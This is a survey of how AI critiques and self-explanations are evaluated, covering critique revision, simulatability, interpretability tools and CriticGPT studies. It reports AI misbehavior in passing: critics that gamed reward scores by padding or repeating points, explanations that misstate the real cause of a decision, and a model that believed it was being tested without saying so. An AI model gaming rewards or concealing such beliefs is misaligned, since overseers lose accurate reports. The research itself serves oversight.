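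Reusing critiques that had led to a repair raised the GPQA Diamond figure to 92.4%. Jin and colleagues take this as a sign that good critiques carry over to other answers to the same question. But these critiques may also have given away the correct answer, which would help repair those other answers too.

They also trained strong models on the critiques that passed a quality filter, so that the models would answer better without a critic. Phi-4's average accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.6% to 68.7% at its best point. A smaller model's accuracy on 121 held-out science questions rose from 38.2% to 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training.

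### Helping people find flaws

Oversight usually involves a person deciding whether to trust an answer, so testing whether critiques help people is more direct. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) reports an early OpenAI experiment in which critiques helped people find about 50% more flaws in summaries. Participants wrote as many criticisms of each summary as they could. Some also saw up to eight model-written critiques, which they could copy, edit or ignore.

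Finding more flaws is only an improvement if the flaws are real, and people might have accepted false critiques. The researchers therefore had some people write misleading summaries, each with a subtle, deliberate flaw. Those writers later checked whether reviewers had found it. Reviewers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with model critiques and 27% of the time without them, a difference of 18 points, with a margin of about 5 points on each rate.

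The writers also judged whether the reviewers' other criticisms were valid. They accepted 71% of criticisms from reviewers who had help and 73% from those who didn't, so the model's critiques didn't noticeably lower the reviewers' standards. Reviewers with help found more flaws, both minor and serious, with the largest increase in minor ones.

The same paper includes the baseline missing from the weak-critic study, which is revision without a critique. When the model revised its own summaries, using a critique worked better than this baseline only if the model first wrote several critiques and kept the one it rated most helpful. Writing eight revisions without a critique and keeping the best seemed to work at least as well, although the results were noisy. The critiques' benefit to people was therefore clearer than their benefit to the model.

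### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

An easier test is to check only the verdict. Many critics compare two answers, discuss their strengths and weaknesses, and pick the better one. If people picked the same answer, the verdict counts as right and the critique counts as good.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* measures how often a right verdict comes with a flawed critique. When a model's verdict matched people's choice between two answers, the researchers compared its critique with one that people had written for the same pair. They summarize the share of right verdicts with flawed critiques as 20% to 30%, but the models they name range from 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 44% for a small open model trained as a judge, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 34%.

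In one of their examples, a model compared two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. It picked the right one, but its reason was that both were factually correct and the winner was better structured. The human critique was that the losing answer contained historical errors.

The researchers found almost no such cases when models solved math problems. The difference comes from how easy it is to be right by luck. Suppose a critic understands 60% of cases and guesses on the rest. With two possible verdicts, it guesses right on half of the remaining 40%, so 80% of its verdicts are right and a quarter of those are lucky. If the answer is instead a number that a guess would match once in a thousand tries, fewer than one in a thousand right answers is lucky.

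How well a right verdict indicates a good critique depends more on the number of possible verdicts than on the subject. Tang and colleagues asked science and engineering graduate students to review critiques of math solutions. Each critique ended in one of two verdicts, "correct" or "wrong". The verdict was right for 81.3% of the critiques, but about a third of those (26.0% of all critiques) had a poor analysis, such as one that missed the real error.

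A critic can also beat chance by relying on surface features that often accompany better answers. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, give an example with two sets of ads that were supposed to be under 100 characters each. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both correctly preferred the second set. o3 identified that the first set broke the limit and left out the product's name. o3-mini praised the second set's emoji and the heading that described its ads as under 100 characters, but didn't check their length. Across the full test, the two models' verdicts were about equally accurate, but o3-mini scored almost 50% lower on giving the same reasons as people.

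The measured rate of wrong reasons depends heavily on the scorer. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the same source of human judgments, the HelpSteer3 dataset, but found wrong reasons behind only 12.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's right verdicts, less than half the earlier figure. Its scorer, Gemini 3 Pro, merged several people's reviews into a reference critique and then decided whether each model's critique matched it. Gemini 3 Pro also had the lowest rate of all, 5.6%, perhaps partly because it was grading its own critiques. In both studies, a critique can count as flawed if its reason is valid but missing from the reference.

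A judge's wrong reasons may do harm even when its verdicts are right. Lai and colleagues compared two judges with similar accuracy, RRM-32B (74.7%) and Qwen3-14B (74.1%). RRM-32B gave wrong reasons for 59% of its right verdicts, and Qwen3-14B for 40%. The researchers trained the same model separately on each judge's rewards. It kept improving with Qwen3-14B's rewards but got much worse with RRM-32B's. They compared only two judges, so the wrong reasons may not have caused the difference.

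### Scoring the reasons as well

To find an automatic way of telling sound critiques from flawed ones, the researchers behind *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* labeled 49 model-written critiques by hand. They then tested how well a language model could predict the labels using three methods:

- **Direct judgment:** the model decides whether the critique is correct, without seeing a human critique.
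- **All-point matching:** the model measures how well the critique's points match those in a human critique.
- **Core-point matching:** the model does the same but ignores minor complaints.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, direct judgment was right on 73% of the critiques, while core-point matching, scored by F1, was right on 92%. The gap was wider with weaker models. Matching raised the figure from 49% to 86% with GPT-5 mini and from 27% to 73% with GPT-4o mini.

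These figures are imprecise because they come from only 49 critiques. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the 95% confidence interval is about 60% to 84% for direct judgment and 81% to 97% for core-point matching. The intervals overlap slightly, but both methods scored the same critiques, so we can compare them critique by critique. Direct judgment made 13 errors and core-point matching made 4. In the case least favorable to matching, the methods made no errors on the same critique, so they disagreed on 17 critiques and matching was right on 13 of them. If the methods were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur about 5% of the time.

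The test is therefore reasonable evidence that matching did better on this dataset, but the size of the advantage is very uncertain. The test also can't show whether core-point matching, which was right on 45 critiques, is better or worse than all-point matching scored by recall, which was right on 46.

Another difference is that matching used a human critique of the same answers and direct judgment did not. The result shows that a human critique is valuable to a grader, but not that direct judgment would do worse than matching if the grader could read the critique too.

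### Turning the score into a reward

All-point recall had the highest accuracy in that test, but it failed as a training reward. The critic learned to write far more points, which raised its reward while its benchmark performance fell.

The researchers switched to F1 over core points. A wrong verdict now earned nothing, a right verdict earned 1, and a right verdict with an F1 above 0.5 earned a bonus. This worked better, but late in long training runs the critic began repeating the same criticism. Its critique scores rose while its verdicts got worse. The researchers then told the scoring model to check for repeated arguments.

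Wang and colleagues guard against a different trick, in which one broad criticism matches several human reasons. Their scorer lets each of the critic's reasons match only one human reason. During testing, every model must also list the same number of reasons, such as five, so none can raise its score by listing more.

Human critiques are expensive, and only 36,255 of the 164,062 pairs used to train the F1-rewarded critic had them. For the other pairs, a second model predicted the bonus. The researchers had to keep updating this model because its accuracy fell as the critic's writing changed. In a smaller experiment, giving the bonus only where human critiques existed worked worse than giving no bonus.

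The bonus improved verdicts slightly. Across seven test sets, a 7-billion-parameter critic picked the better answer 63.4% of the time on average with the bonus and 61.6% without it. (The paper gives the average with the bonus as 64.8%, but its seven listed scores average 63.4%.) The critiques also became less bland, using "unusable" and "incorrect" more often and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often.

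The researchers then tested whether these critiques were more useful. Gemini 2.5 Pro revised a small model's answers, with instructions to make only the changes the critiques called for. On HumanEval+, a coding test, 87.2% of the revised programs passed with critiques from the critic trained with the bonus, compared with 82.3% for a critic trained on verdicts alone. On math problems the difference was smaller, 68.4% against 67.0%.

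They also trained two chatbots, each with rewards from one of the critics. Averaged across four judge models, the chatbot trained with the bonus-trained critic won 52% of comparisons against the other, lost 39% and tied the rest.

### When the result misjudges the critique

A strong reviser may succeed despite a poor critique. When Gemini 2.5 Pro revised a small model's programs, the pass rate rose from 77.1% to 87.2%, but much of that gain may come from Gemini's own ability, since it is much more capable than the small model. Comparing two critics with the same reviser is fairer, but it doesn't show how either compares with no critique. The revision test that Li and colleagues use for EnGRICH measures an even broader effect, the combined gain from sampling several answers, choosing among them and revising.

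When Jin and colleagues chose critiques for training, keeping every critique that came before a right answer would have let in vague ones that contributed nothing. They therefore also required each critique to pass a rubric check for relevance and usefulness. A critique also deserves no credit for a better revision that ignored it. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) uses separate grading prompts for the quality of a critique and for how well the revision followed it.

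Researchers can also change only the critique. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) does this by adding one type of error at a time to human critiques of video captions. If the revised captions get worse, the added error is the likely cause.

Correction tests also tend to ignore how long a critique takes to read. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) studied critics for web pages. Revised pages scored 38.5 on average after one critic's shortest critiques and 54.0 after its longest. The study didn't control length, and other critics showed a weaker pattern, so the extra words may not have caused the improvement. Even if they did, a busy reader might prefer a shorter critique.

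Conversely, a corrector can fail despite a good critique. *Feedback Friction* (2025) gave models strong feedback and ten chances to correct their answers. On AIME, a math competition, even the best models ended 15% to 25% below the accuracy they could have reached by fully using the feedback. On GPQA, they ended 3% to 8% below it. No model exceeded 20% accuracy on five-digit multiplication in base 16. A critic scored by these corrections would look worse than it is. Saunders and colleagues likewise found that small models barely improved their summaries with or without a critique. Testing each critique with several correctors of different strengths would help distinguish a bad critique from a weak corrector.

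A true critique may also leave the answer unchanged. In *CriticGen* (2026), 73% of revisions improved the answer on the criterion under review, 20% left it unchanged and 7% made it worse. An unchanged answer might mean that the critique was useless, that the reviser couldn't act on it, or that there was nothing to fix. Grading critics only by whether the answer improves therefore gives little credit to a critic that correctly approves a sound answer.

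Some researchers therefore reward critics for both right verdicts and successful revisions, as in *RefCritic* (2025). *Critique-RL* (2025) first trains the critic to give right verdicts, then trains it to help with revisions while still rewarding right verdicts. Removing both the second-stage verdict reward and a penalty for drifting too far from the first-stage critic made the critic much worse at judging answers and the revised answers less accurate. The experiment doesn't show which mattered more, because it removed both at once.

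Even together, the two tests can miss a true and important point. In an example from Tang and colleagues, a small model was asked how many digits follow the decimal point when $1/2^{10}$ is written as a decimal. It correctly answered 10, but its stated method, multiplying "the base by the number of digits", makes no sense. A critique that points this out changes neither the final answer nor the verdict that the answer is correct, but it would help someone decide whether to trust the model with the next problem.

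## Can an explanation be scored by what it helps people predict?

People often read an explanation of a decision to learn what the model will do next. Suppose a model refuses a refund and explains that the receipt was missing. A shop manager will expect it to approve the same request with a receipt. Researchers can test that prediction by adding the receipt and running the model again. Like a test of a critique's utility, this test needs no reference text, and two very different explanations can both score well.

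### Plausible and faithful explanations

A plausible explanation convinces its reader because its facts are right and its reasoning makes sense. A faithful explanation gives the real reason for the decision. Suppose a model refuses a refund and explains that the receipt was missing. That explanation is plausible, since many shops require receipts, but it is unfaithful if the model refused because the item cost more than $100.

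A faithful explanation can also describe a bad rule. *Self-CTRL* (2026), a paper on training models to explain themselves consistently, gives the example of a model that refuses prompts if and only if they contain the word "bomb". An accurate explanation of that rule would help an auditor predict when the model will refuse harmless requests.

Comparing a model's explanation with a human-written one mainly measures plausibility, because the human explained the answer without knowing how the model reached it. This is clearest when the model is wrong. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a question where the right answer is A but the model chooses B. An explanation that supports A will share more words with the human explanation and get a higher BLEU score, even though it can't be the reason the model chose B.

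### Measuring the gain in prediction

Simulatability is how well an observer can predict a model's output. The observer can be a person or another model. The basic test of an explanation has three steps:

1. The observer sees the input and predicts the model's output.
2. The observer sees the explanation as well and predicts again.
3. Researchers compare both predictions with the real output.

The score is the gain in accuracy:

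$$\text{gain} = \text{accuracy with the explanation} - \text{accuracy without it}$$

If an observer correctly predicts 70 of 100 refund decisions without explanations and 85 with them, the gain is 15 points. An observer who starts at 90 can't gain that much, so some researchers divide the gain by the largest gain possible. Going from 70 to 85 then scores the same as going from 90 to 95, because each removes half of the observer's errors.

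An explanation can score well on this test just by revealing the output. "I refused because this request doesn't qualify for a refund" lets the observer predict the decision perfectly without giving the reason for it. Hase and colleagues call this leakage. They don't consider it a fault in itself, since good explanations often mention the decision, but they want to stop it from dominating the score.

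Their test for leakage is whether the observer can name the output from the explanation alone, without the input. They calculate the gain separately for explanations that leak and explanations that don't, then average the two:

$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{gain}_{\text{leaking}} + \text{gain}_{\text{non-leaking}}\right)$$

Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) gives equal weight to the average gain from explanations that leak and the average gain from those that don't. Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak, and they raise the observer's accuracy from 65% to 100%. The other 20 lower it from 65% to 55%. The ordinary gain, averaged over all 100 explanations, is 26 points, but LAS is only 12.5, the average of 35 and −10.

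Hase and colleagues tried four ways of training T5, a small language model, to answer questions and explain its answers. They used another copy of T5 as the observer. The table shows the results for entailment questions.

| Source of explanations | Observer's accuracy | BLEU | LAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.4% | – | 4.3 |
| One model, explaining without seeing the answer | 93.7% | 19.5 | −15.8 |
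| One model, explaining its chosen answer | 100.0% | 19.4 | 4.3 |
| Separate models, explaining without seeing the answer | 93.9% | 20.0 | 0.6 |
| Separate models, explaining every possible answer | 99.8% | 20.9 | 6.7 |

The four sets of model explanations had almost the same BLEU score, but one set badly misled the observer. High observer accuracy didn't guarantee a good LAS either, since the observer was right 93.7% of the time even with the misleading set.

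One weakness of LAS is that a few explanations can dominate the score. About 97% of the human explanations for entailment leaked, so the other 3% received half the weight. The best model scored 6.7, with a margin of error of 4.5 points either way, which is too wide to show that its explanations were better than people's.

Hase and colleagues collected 902 human ratings of explanations on a five-point scale, and the ratings didn't track LAS. Leakage predicted the ratings best, so people tended to prefer explanations that gave away the answer.

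### Predicting answers to changed questions

Leakage matters less if the observer has to predict the model's answer to a different question. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) developed this test for free-form explanations in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*. They call the different questions counterfactuals and call the ability to predict the model's answers to them counterfactual simulatability.

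In one example, GPT-4 was asked whether it is hard to get a BLT (a bacon sandwich) in Casablanca. It answered "yes" and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to get there too, but GPT-4 answered "no" to that question. The explanation was factually sound, but it misled the reader about how the model would answer.

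Chen and colleagues had language models write related questions, and asked people to predict an answer only where the explanation implied one. "Omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that pigs can use chopsticks. "Omnivores can eat meat" implies nothing about chopsticks, so that question would not count. The questions that remain give two scores:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{predictions that match the model's answers}}{\text{all predictions the explanation implies}}$$

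$$\text{generality} = 1 - \text{average similarity between those questions}$$

If an explanation implies answers to six of ten questions, and the model gives five of those answers, the explanation's precision is 5/6, or 0.83. Its generality is low if all six questions are about pork dishes in Casablanca, and higher if they cover religious diets around the world.

Precision doesn't penalize an explanation for implying few answers, and generality may not either. Generality measures how different the questions an explanation answers are from one another, not how many there are, so an explanation that implies answers to two unrelated questions can have higher generality than one that implies answers to nine similar ones.

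On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4, compared with 50% for guessing. Chen and colleagues didn't measure how well people would have predicted the answers without an explanation, so these figures don't show how much the explanations helped. To check that the test could detect bad explanations, they made a model defend the answer it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83% to 38%.

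Precision was almost unrelated to plausibility. Across four explanations of the same question, the two correlated at between 0.01 and 0.02, while different people's plausibility ratings correlated at about 0.38. Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore not make its behavior any more predictable.

### Tests on newer models

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, added the missing baseline and tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on seven datasets. In six, the models made yes-or-no judgments about people, such as whether a patient has heart disease. In the seventh, they chose between outcomes in moral dilemmas. After each model explained its answer, five other language models predicted that model's answer to a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it. In the six datasets about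 people, the similar case came from the same real data and differed from the original in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure.

Every model's explanations raised the observers' average accuracy, by 4 to 11 points depending on the model, which removed 11% to 37% of their errors. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because a model doesn't always give the same answer to the same question. Even so, the best possible predictions would have removed 78% of the errors for Qwen3-32B, while its explanations removed 36%.

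Results varied widely around the average, depending on the subject. Explanations removed 43% of prediction errors on diabetes cases but only 6% on moral dilemmas, where some models' explanations made predictions worse. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It continued straight, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, contrary to its explanation.

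Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predict wrongly after reading it. The rate was about 6% to 9% for the newest commercial models and up to 15% for the smallest open model. The definition doesn't require the explanation to have changed anyone's prediction, so some observers may have been wrong without it.

The size of a gain also depends on which changes researchers test. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded models for written reasoning that helped another model predict their answers. In one setting, they planted a cue in the question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X", and the other model had to predict the answer after the cue was removed. Training improved the predicting model's score by 35 points. When the changed questions were more varied, such as the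 same question about a different mixture, the improvement was only 2 points. The gain on cues also didn't carry over to cues that argued against an answer. A good result on planted cues is therefore weak evidence that a model explains its ordinary decisions well.

Most of these results come from language models acting as observers. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used people as well, again comparing predictions before and after they saw an explanation. Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies the same design to both the model's own rationale and a written summary of which input features mattered most.

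### Describing what happens inside a network

Some explanations describe a model's internal activity instead of its decisions. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers look for patterns in the activations, called features, that respond to a particular kind of content, and give each one a short description. A tool called a sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into such features.

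One way to score a description is to test whether a reader can use it to tell where the feature is active. The reader sees a mix of passages and marks the ones that fit the description. Suppose a feature is active in complaints about canceled flights. The test has ten passages where it is active and ten where it isn't. The inactive passages could be random text or something harder, such as hotel reviews and train timetables. The results might look like this:

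| Description | Accuracy with random text | Accuracy with other travel text |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints about canceled flights | 100% | 100% |
| Travel | 95% | 50% |
| Complaints about flights canceled by snow | 65% | 65% |
| Text with a strong tone | 70% | 55% |

The broad description, "travel", does almost as well as the right one against random text, because random text is rarely about travel. It is useless against other travel text, because the reader marks every passage as active. The narrow description misses most of the active passages in both tests. The vague description leaves the reader partly guessing.

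The score also depends on which active passages researchers choose. If they use only those where the feature is strongest, a description can score perfectly but miss weaker activity, for example in passages about delayed trains.

Even a perfect score wouldn't show how the feature affects the model's output. It could be active in every complaint about a canceled flight without changing the reply. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) therefore used automated descriptions to help select individual neurons by both what activates them and what they add to a model's output. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. This test measures how useful the neurons are, so it supports the descriptions only indirectly.

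A newer approach translates a whole activation into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two language models together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the higher the reward.

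This is also a prediction test, but the observer is a model that predicts numbers. A description could score well by listing what the activation contains without explaining how it affects the model's behavior. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to interpret, but they found that the descriptions became more informative during training. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

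In its December *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team explains that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which could make the reasoning they do write less useful for catching misbehavior. The team therefore considers it more urgent to improve and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. It also investigates why models misbehave, and the answer often depends on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

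### Do these descriptions help predict behavior?

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether internal descriptions help an observer predict what a model will do. They first looked for surprising behavior in ordinary conversations, then edited the prompts to find what caused it. For example, Gemma 3 27B described a function called with 10 and 2 as returning values from 2 to 9, when the real range was 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

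The observer, Claude Opus 4.8, read each conversation and estimated the chance that a particular edit would change the behavior. It could also query one of three tools: a sparse autoencoder, a natural-language autoencoder of the kind Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built, or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

None of the tools helped. The researchers measured how often the observer gave a higher probability to an edit that mattered than to one that didn't, where 0.5 is chance. Across 1,294 possible edits to Gemma's prompts, the score was 0.814 without a tool and between 0.808 and 0.812 with one. GPT-5.5 didn't benefit either. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse with the natural-language autoencoder, and its score fell from 0.793 to 0.654.

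The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the resulting behavior, but not the connection between them. Among 479 edits that changed the behavior, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly included the cause for only three.

Without that connection, a description can lead to a wrong prediction. In one case, a user asked about streamers' goals without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up "xqc", a name it had copied from a default setting in an unrelated tool. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the observer wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

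These tools had worked better in earlier tests on models that researchers had trained to hide an unusual behavior. Such training often leaves traces of content that isn't in the prompt, and that content stands out. The cause of ordinary behavior is usually in the prompt, where the observer can read it without a tool.

One defense of the tools is that they suggest causes for researchers to test, even if they can't confirm those causes. Karvonen and colleagues checked this with four behaviors that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had investigated. They gave two older Claude models a description of each behavior but no internal data, and asked for likely causes. At least 60% of the time, the models' first three guesses included the cause the tool had found. But the researchers already knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier.

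The test also covers only causes that someone can check by editing a prompt. Interpretability tools would be most valuable where this check isn't possible, such as for a model's unstated belief that it is being tested. Karvonen and colleagues treat their result as a bad sign for those cases, but it isn't direct evidence about them.

### Good predictions from the wrong cause

The main objection to all these scores is that an explanation can predict behavior well and still misstate its cause. For example, consider the earlier model that refuses refunds on items over $100 but gives a missing receipt as the reason. Suppose that in 90 of 100 past requests, either the item cost over $100 and the receipt was missing, or neither was true. An observer who believes the explanation will correctly predict 90% of the decisions. But a refused customer who finds the receipt and applies again will still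 be refused, because the item costs over $100.

Changing only the receipt would expose the error. When two features usually occur together, though, real records contain few cases that differ in only one of them. This is a drawback of the natural data that Mayne and colleagues use, which they chose because artificial edits can create impossible cases, such as patients with contradictory medical records. Karvonen and colleagues instead try to change one thing at a time, which isolates causes better but can miss the effects of several features acting together.

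Mayne and colleagues also tested whether a model's explanations contain information that only that model has. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, such as Claude instead of GPT-5. The original explanations removed 30% to 36% of the observers' errors, and the replacements removed 28% to 33%. The researchers interpret this difference as evidence of self-knowledge. But the replacements achieved about nine-tenths of the gain, even though the models that wrote them had no access to how the decision was made. Those models may often have identified the real cause, since different models can reason alike. Still, a high score alone is weak evidence that a model is reporting on its own reasoning.

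Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage in a related test. They trained two models on the same data to predict how prompt edits would change the behavior of one of them. The model predicting its own behavior did no better than the other.

A faithful explanation can also fail the prediction test. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. The observer then has to predict whether the model will answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The explanation may be accurate, but the observer also needs to know what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill.

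### How the observer changes the score

The same explanations help some observers much more than others. The table shows the results for the five observers that Mayne and colleagues used.

| Observer | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 33% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 36% |
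| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 23% |

The two strongest observers gained least, even after adjusting for their better starting point. They judged only about a sixth as many cases as the others, so the comparison isn't exact. The observers agreed fairly well on which models explained themselves best (0.75, where 1 is complete agreement), so the rankings are more dependable than the size of any gain.

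Part of the gain comes from correcting observers' bias toward predicting change. When a model's answer stayed the same, observers without an explanation wrongly predicted a change 17–39% of the time. Explanations reduced this to 12–20%. An explanation might do this by revealing which factors affect the model's answers, or simply by making observers expect the answers to stay the same.

Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behavior, based on the results of the prompt edits. This helped weak observers predict the behavior but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong.

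Model observers are also imperfect substitutes for people. When three of the researchers on the 2020 study acted as observers on 600 examples, their gains on individual examples correlated only 0.29 with T5's. People were better at predicting people's answers and T5 was better at predicting the model's, by about 13 points on average. An explanation that helps a model predict another model may therefore help a human reader much less.

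## Do human side-by-side judgments pick the better critique?

In a side-by-side judgment, a person reads two or more critiques of the same work and picks the better one. This doesn't require a reference critique or a later task with a checkable result, so it suits work for which many different critiques could be correct. People agree more often about which critique is better when they already know of a fault it should mention. When they don't, padding, confident wording and claims they can't check may sway them.

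### Why people compare instead of scoring

Suppose Ann is a harsh rater and Ben a generous one. Ann gives a good critique 4 out of 7, and Ben gives a poor one 5. The poor critique scores higher, although both raters might have preferred the good one if they had seen the two together. In a side-by-side comparison, a rater's harshness affects both critiques equally, so it doesn't change which one the rater prefers.

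Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2025), in *Peer reviews of peer reviews*, estimated how much harshness matters when people judge critiques. At the 2022 NeurIPS conference, 7,740 volunteers rated reviews of submitted papers on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers modeled the score that rater $j$ gave to review $i$ as

$$y_{ij} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{ij}$$

Here $f_i$ is the quality of the review, $b_j$ is the rater's general leniency, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is everything else, including careless mistakes and personal taste. Among raters who had not handled the paper themselves, the variance of leniency was 0.44 times that of quality, and the variance of everything else was 1.47 times that of quality. Quality therefore accounts for about 34% of the variation in single scores. When the same person rates two reviews, $b_j$ drops out of the difference between the scores, and quality accounts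 for about 41% of the variation in that difference. By this estimate, comparison helps, but most of the variation still comes from sources other than quality.

*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) traces side-by-side judgment to Thurstone's work in 1927 and cites studies in which it made teachers' assessment of student writing more consistent and accurate. Recent experiments on other material have had similar results. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgment, each expert's ranking correlated with the group's at 0.78 to 0.92 when the experts compared pairs, and at 0.71 to 0.87 when they scored items one at a time. The experts also used the rating scale differently, with one giving the lowest or highest possible score 10% of the time and another 81%. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*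 (2026) also found that raters agreed more when they compared items, though it had only eight raters.

Comparing outputs can also be faster than grading them with a rubric. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), researchers deliberately varied the quality of the outputs. People took a median of 1.92 minutes to compare two outputs and 4.73 minutes to apply an expert-written rubric, and the comparisons matched the intended quality ranking more closely. But people picked the higher-quality output only 66.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

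### Turning choices into a ranking

Researchers often summarize many comparisons with Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. Each critic gets a rating $R$, and the ratings predict how often raters will prefer one critic to another:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

If critic A is rated 100 points above critic B, the exponent is −0.25 and A's predicted win rate is 1/1.56, or 64%. A lead of 200 points gives 76%.

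The predictions depend only on the differences between Elo ratings, so adding 500 points to every rating changes none of the predictions. A high rating therefore shows that raters preferred a critic to the others, but not that the critic is good.

The formula also assumes that a single number can represent each critic's quality, so it can't reproduce circular preferences. Raters might prefer critic A to B because A's critiques are more accurate, B to C because B's are shorter, and C to A because C's cover more. This matters for critiques because they can be good in different ways.

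### The CriticGPT experiment

The best-known use of side-by-side judgment on critiques is OpenAI's 2024 study of CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model trained to find errors in answers, mostly computer code. McAleese and colleagues collected most of their training data in four steps:

1. A contractor took a program that ChatGPT had written and planted a subtle bug in it.
2. The contractor wrote a description of the bug, as if they had caught it in a code review.
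3. The contractor tried the bug on a model critic and looked for one that the critic missed in at least one of three attempts.
4. The contractor read four critiques of the program together, without seeing where each came from, and rated them.

In one example, a function was supposed to return several separate empty lists. The contractor changed it to return the same list several times, so editing one would change them all. A useful critique would explain this bug, while a less useful one might only complain that the function's name is not very descriptive.

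The contractors rated each critique from 1 to 7 on coverage, the planted bug, trivial complaints, invented problems, conciseness, and overall quality relative to the other three. The researchers used these scores to order the critiques within each set of four, so a critique that got 2 for coverage beat one that got 1 on that measure.

During training, one of the four critiques came from the contractor's own description of the bug. Contractors tended to rate their own critiques higher than independent raters did, so nobody rated their own in the final evaluation.

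The researchers trained a reward model to predict the contractors' overall rankings, then trained CriticGPT to earn a high reward. They compared its critiques with ones written by contractors who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique.

### What the raters preferred

On naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to the human one 62.8% of the time. McAleese and colleagues give a 69% confidence interval of 60.5% to 65.1%, so a 95% interval would run from about 58% to 67%. On planted bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique more than 80% of the time.

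The lower figure is the better guide to ordinary use, because CriticGPT had trained mainly on planted bugs and learned not to report kinds of error that were rare among them. But the natural bugs were also unrepresentative. The researchers chose answers in which a person had already pointed out a clear fault, so these bugs were easier for people to find than the planted ones.

McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' weaker results mostly to shorter reviews, and then to gaps in their knowledge of particular programming libraries and the difficulty of the bugs. They believe some people could have beaten the models.

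CriticGPT also had a setting for the balance between coverage and false claims. A search procedure wrote 28 candidate critiques and kept the one with the highest total of

$$\text{reward score} + \lambda \times \text{number of passages criticized}$$

A larger $\lambda$ favored longer critiques and so shifted the balance toward coverage. The researchers didn't know which balance would most help people who rely on critiques to grade answers. To find out, they would have had to collect a separate set of grades and train a separate model on them for each value of $\lambda$.

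Teams of people and models struck a better balance between covering a lot and avoiding invented or trivial problems. Contractors started from a critique by CriticGPT and could delete, edit or add comments. They often deleted comments and less often added them. The resulting critiques covered far more than critiques contractors wrote alone, and about as much as CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented or trivial problems than CriticGPT's critiques, but more than the contractors' own.

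Raters' overall preferences did not reflect this improvement. They preferred the teams' critiques to the unaided human ones 60.4% of the time, no better than the 62.8% for CriticGPT alone. A developer who looked only at win rates would have seen no reason to add a person, even though doing so removed false claims.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which weren't about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, they found that the critique had identified a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time.

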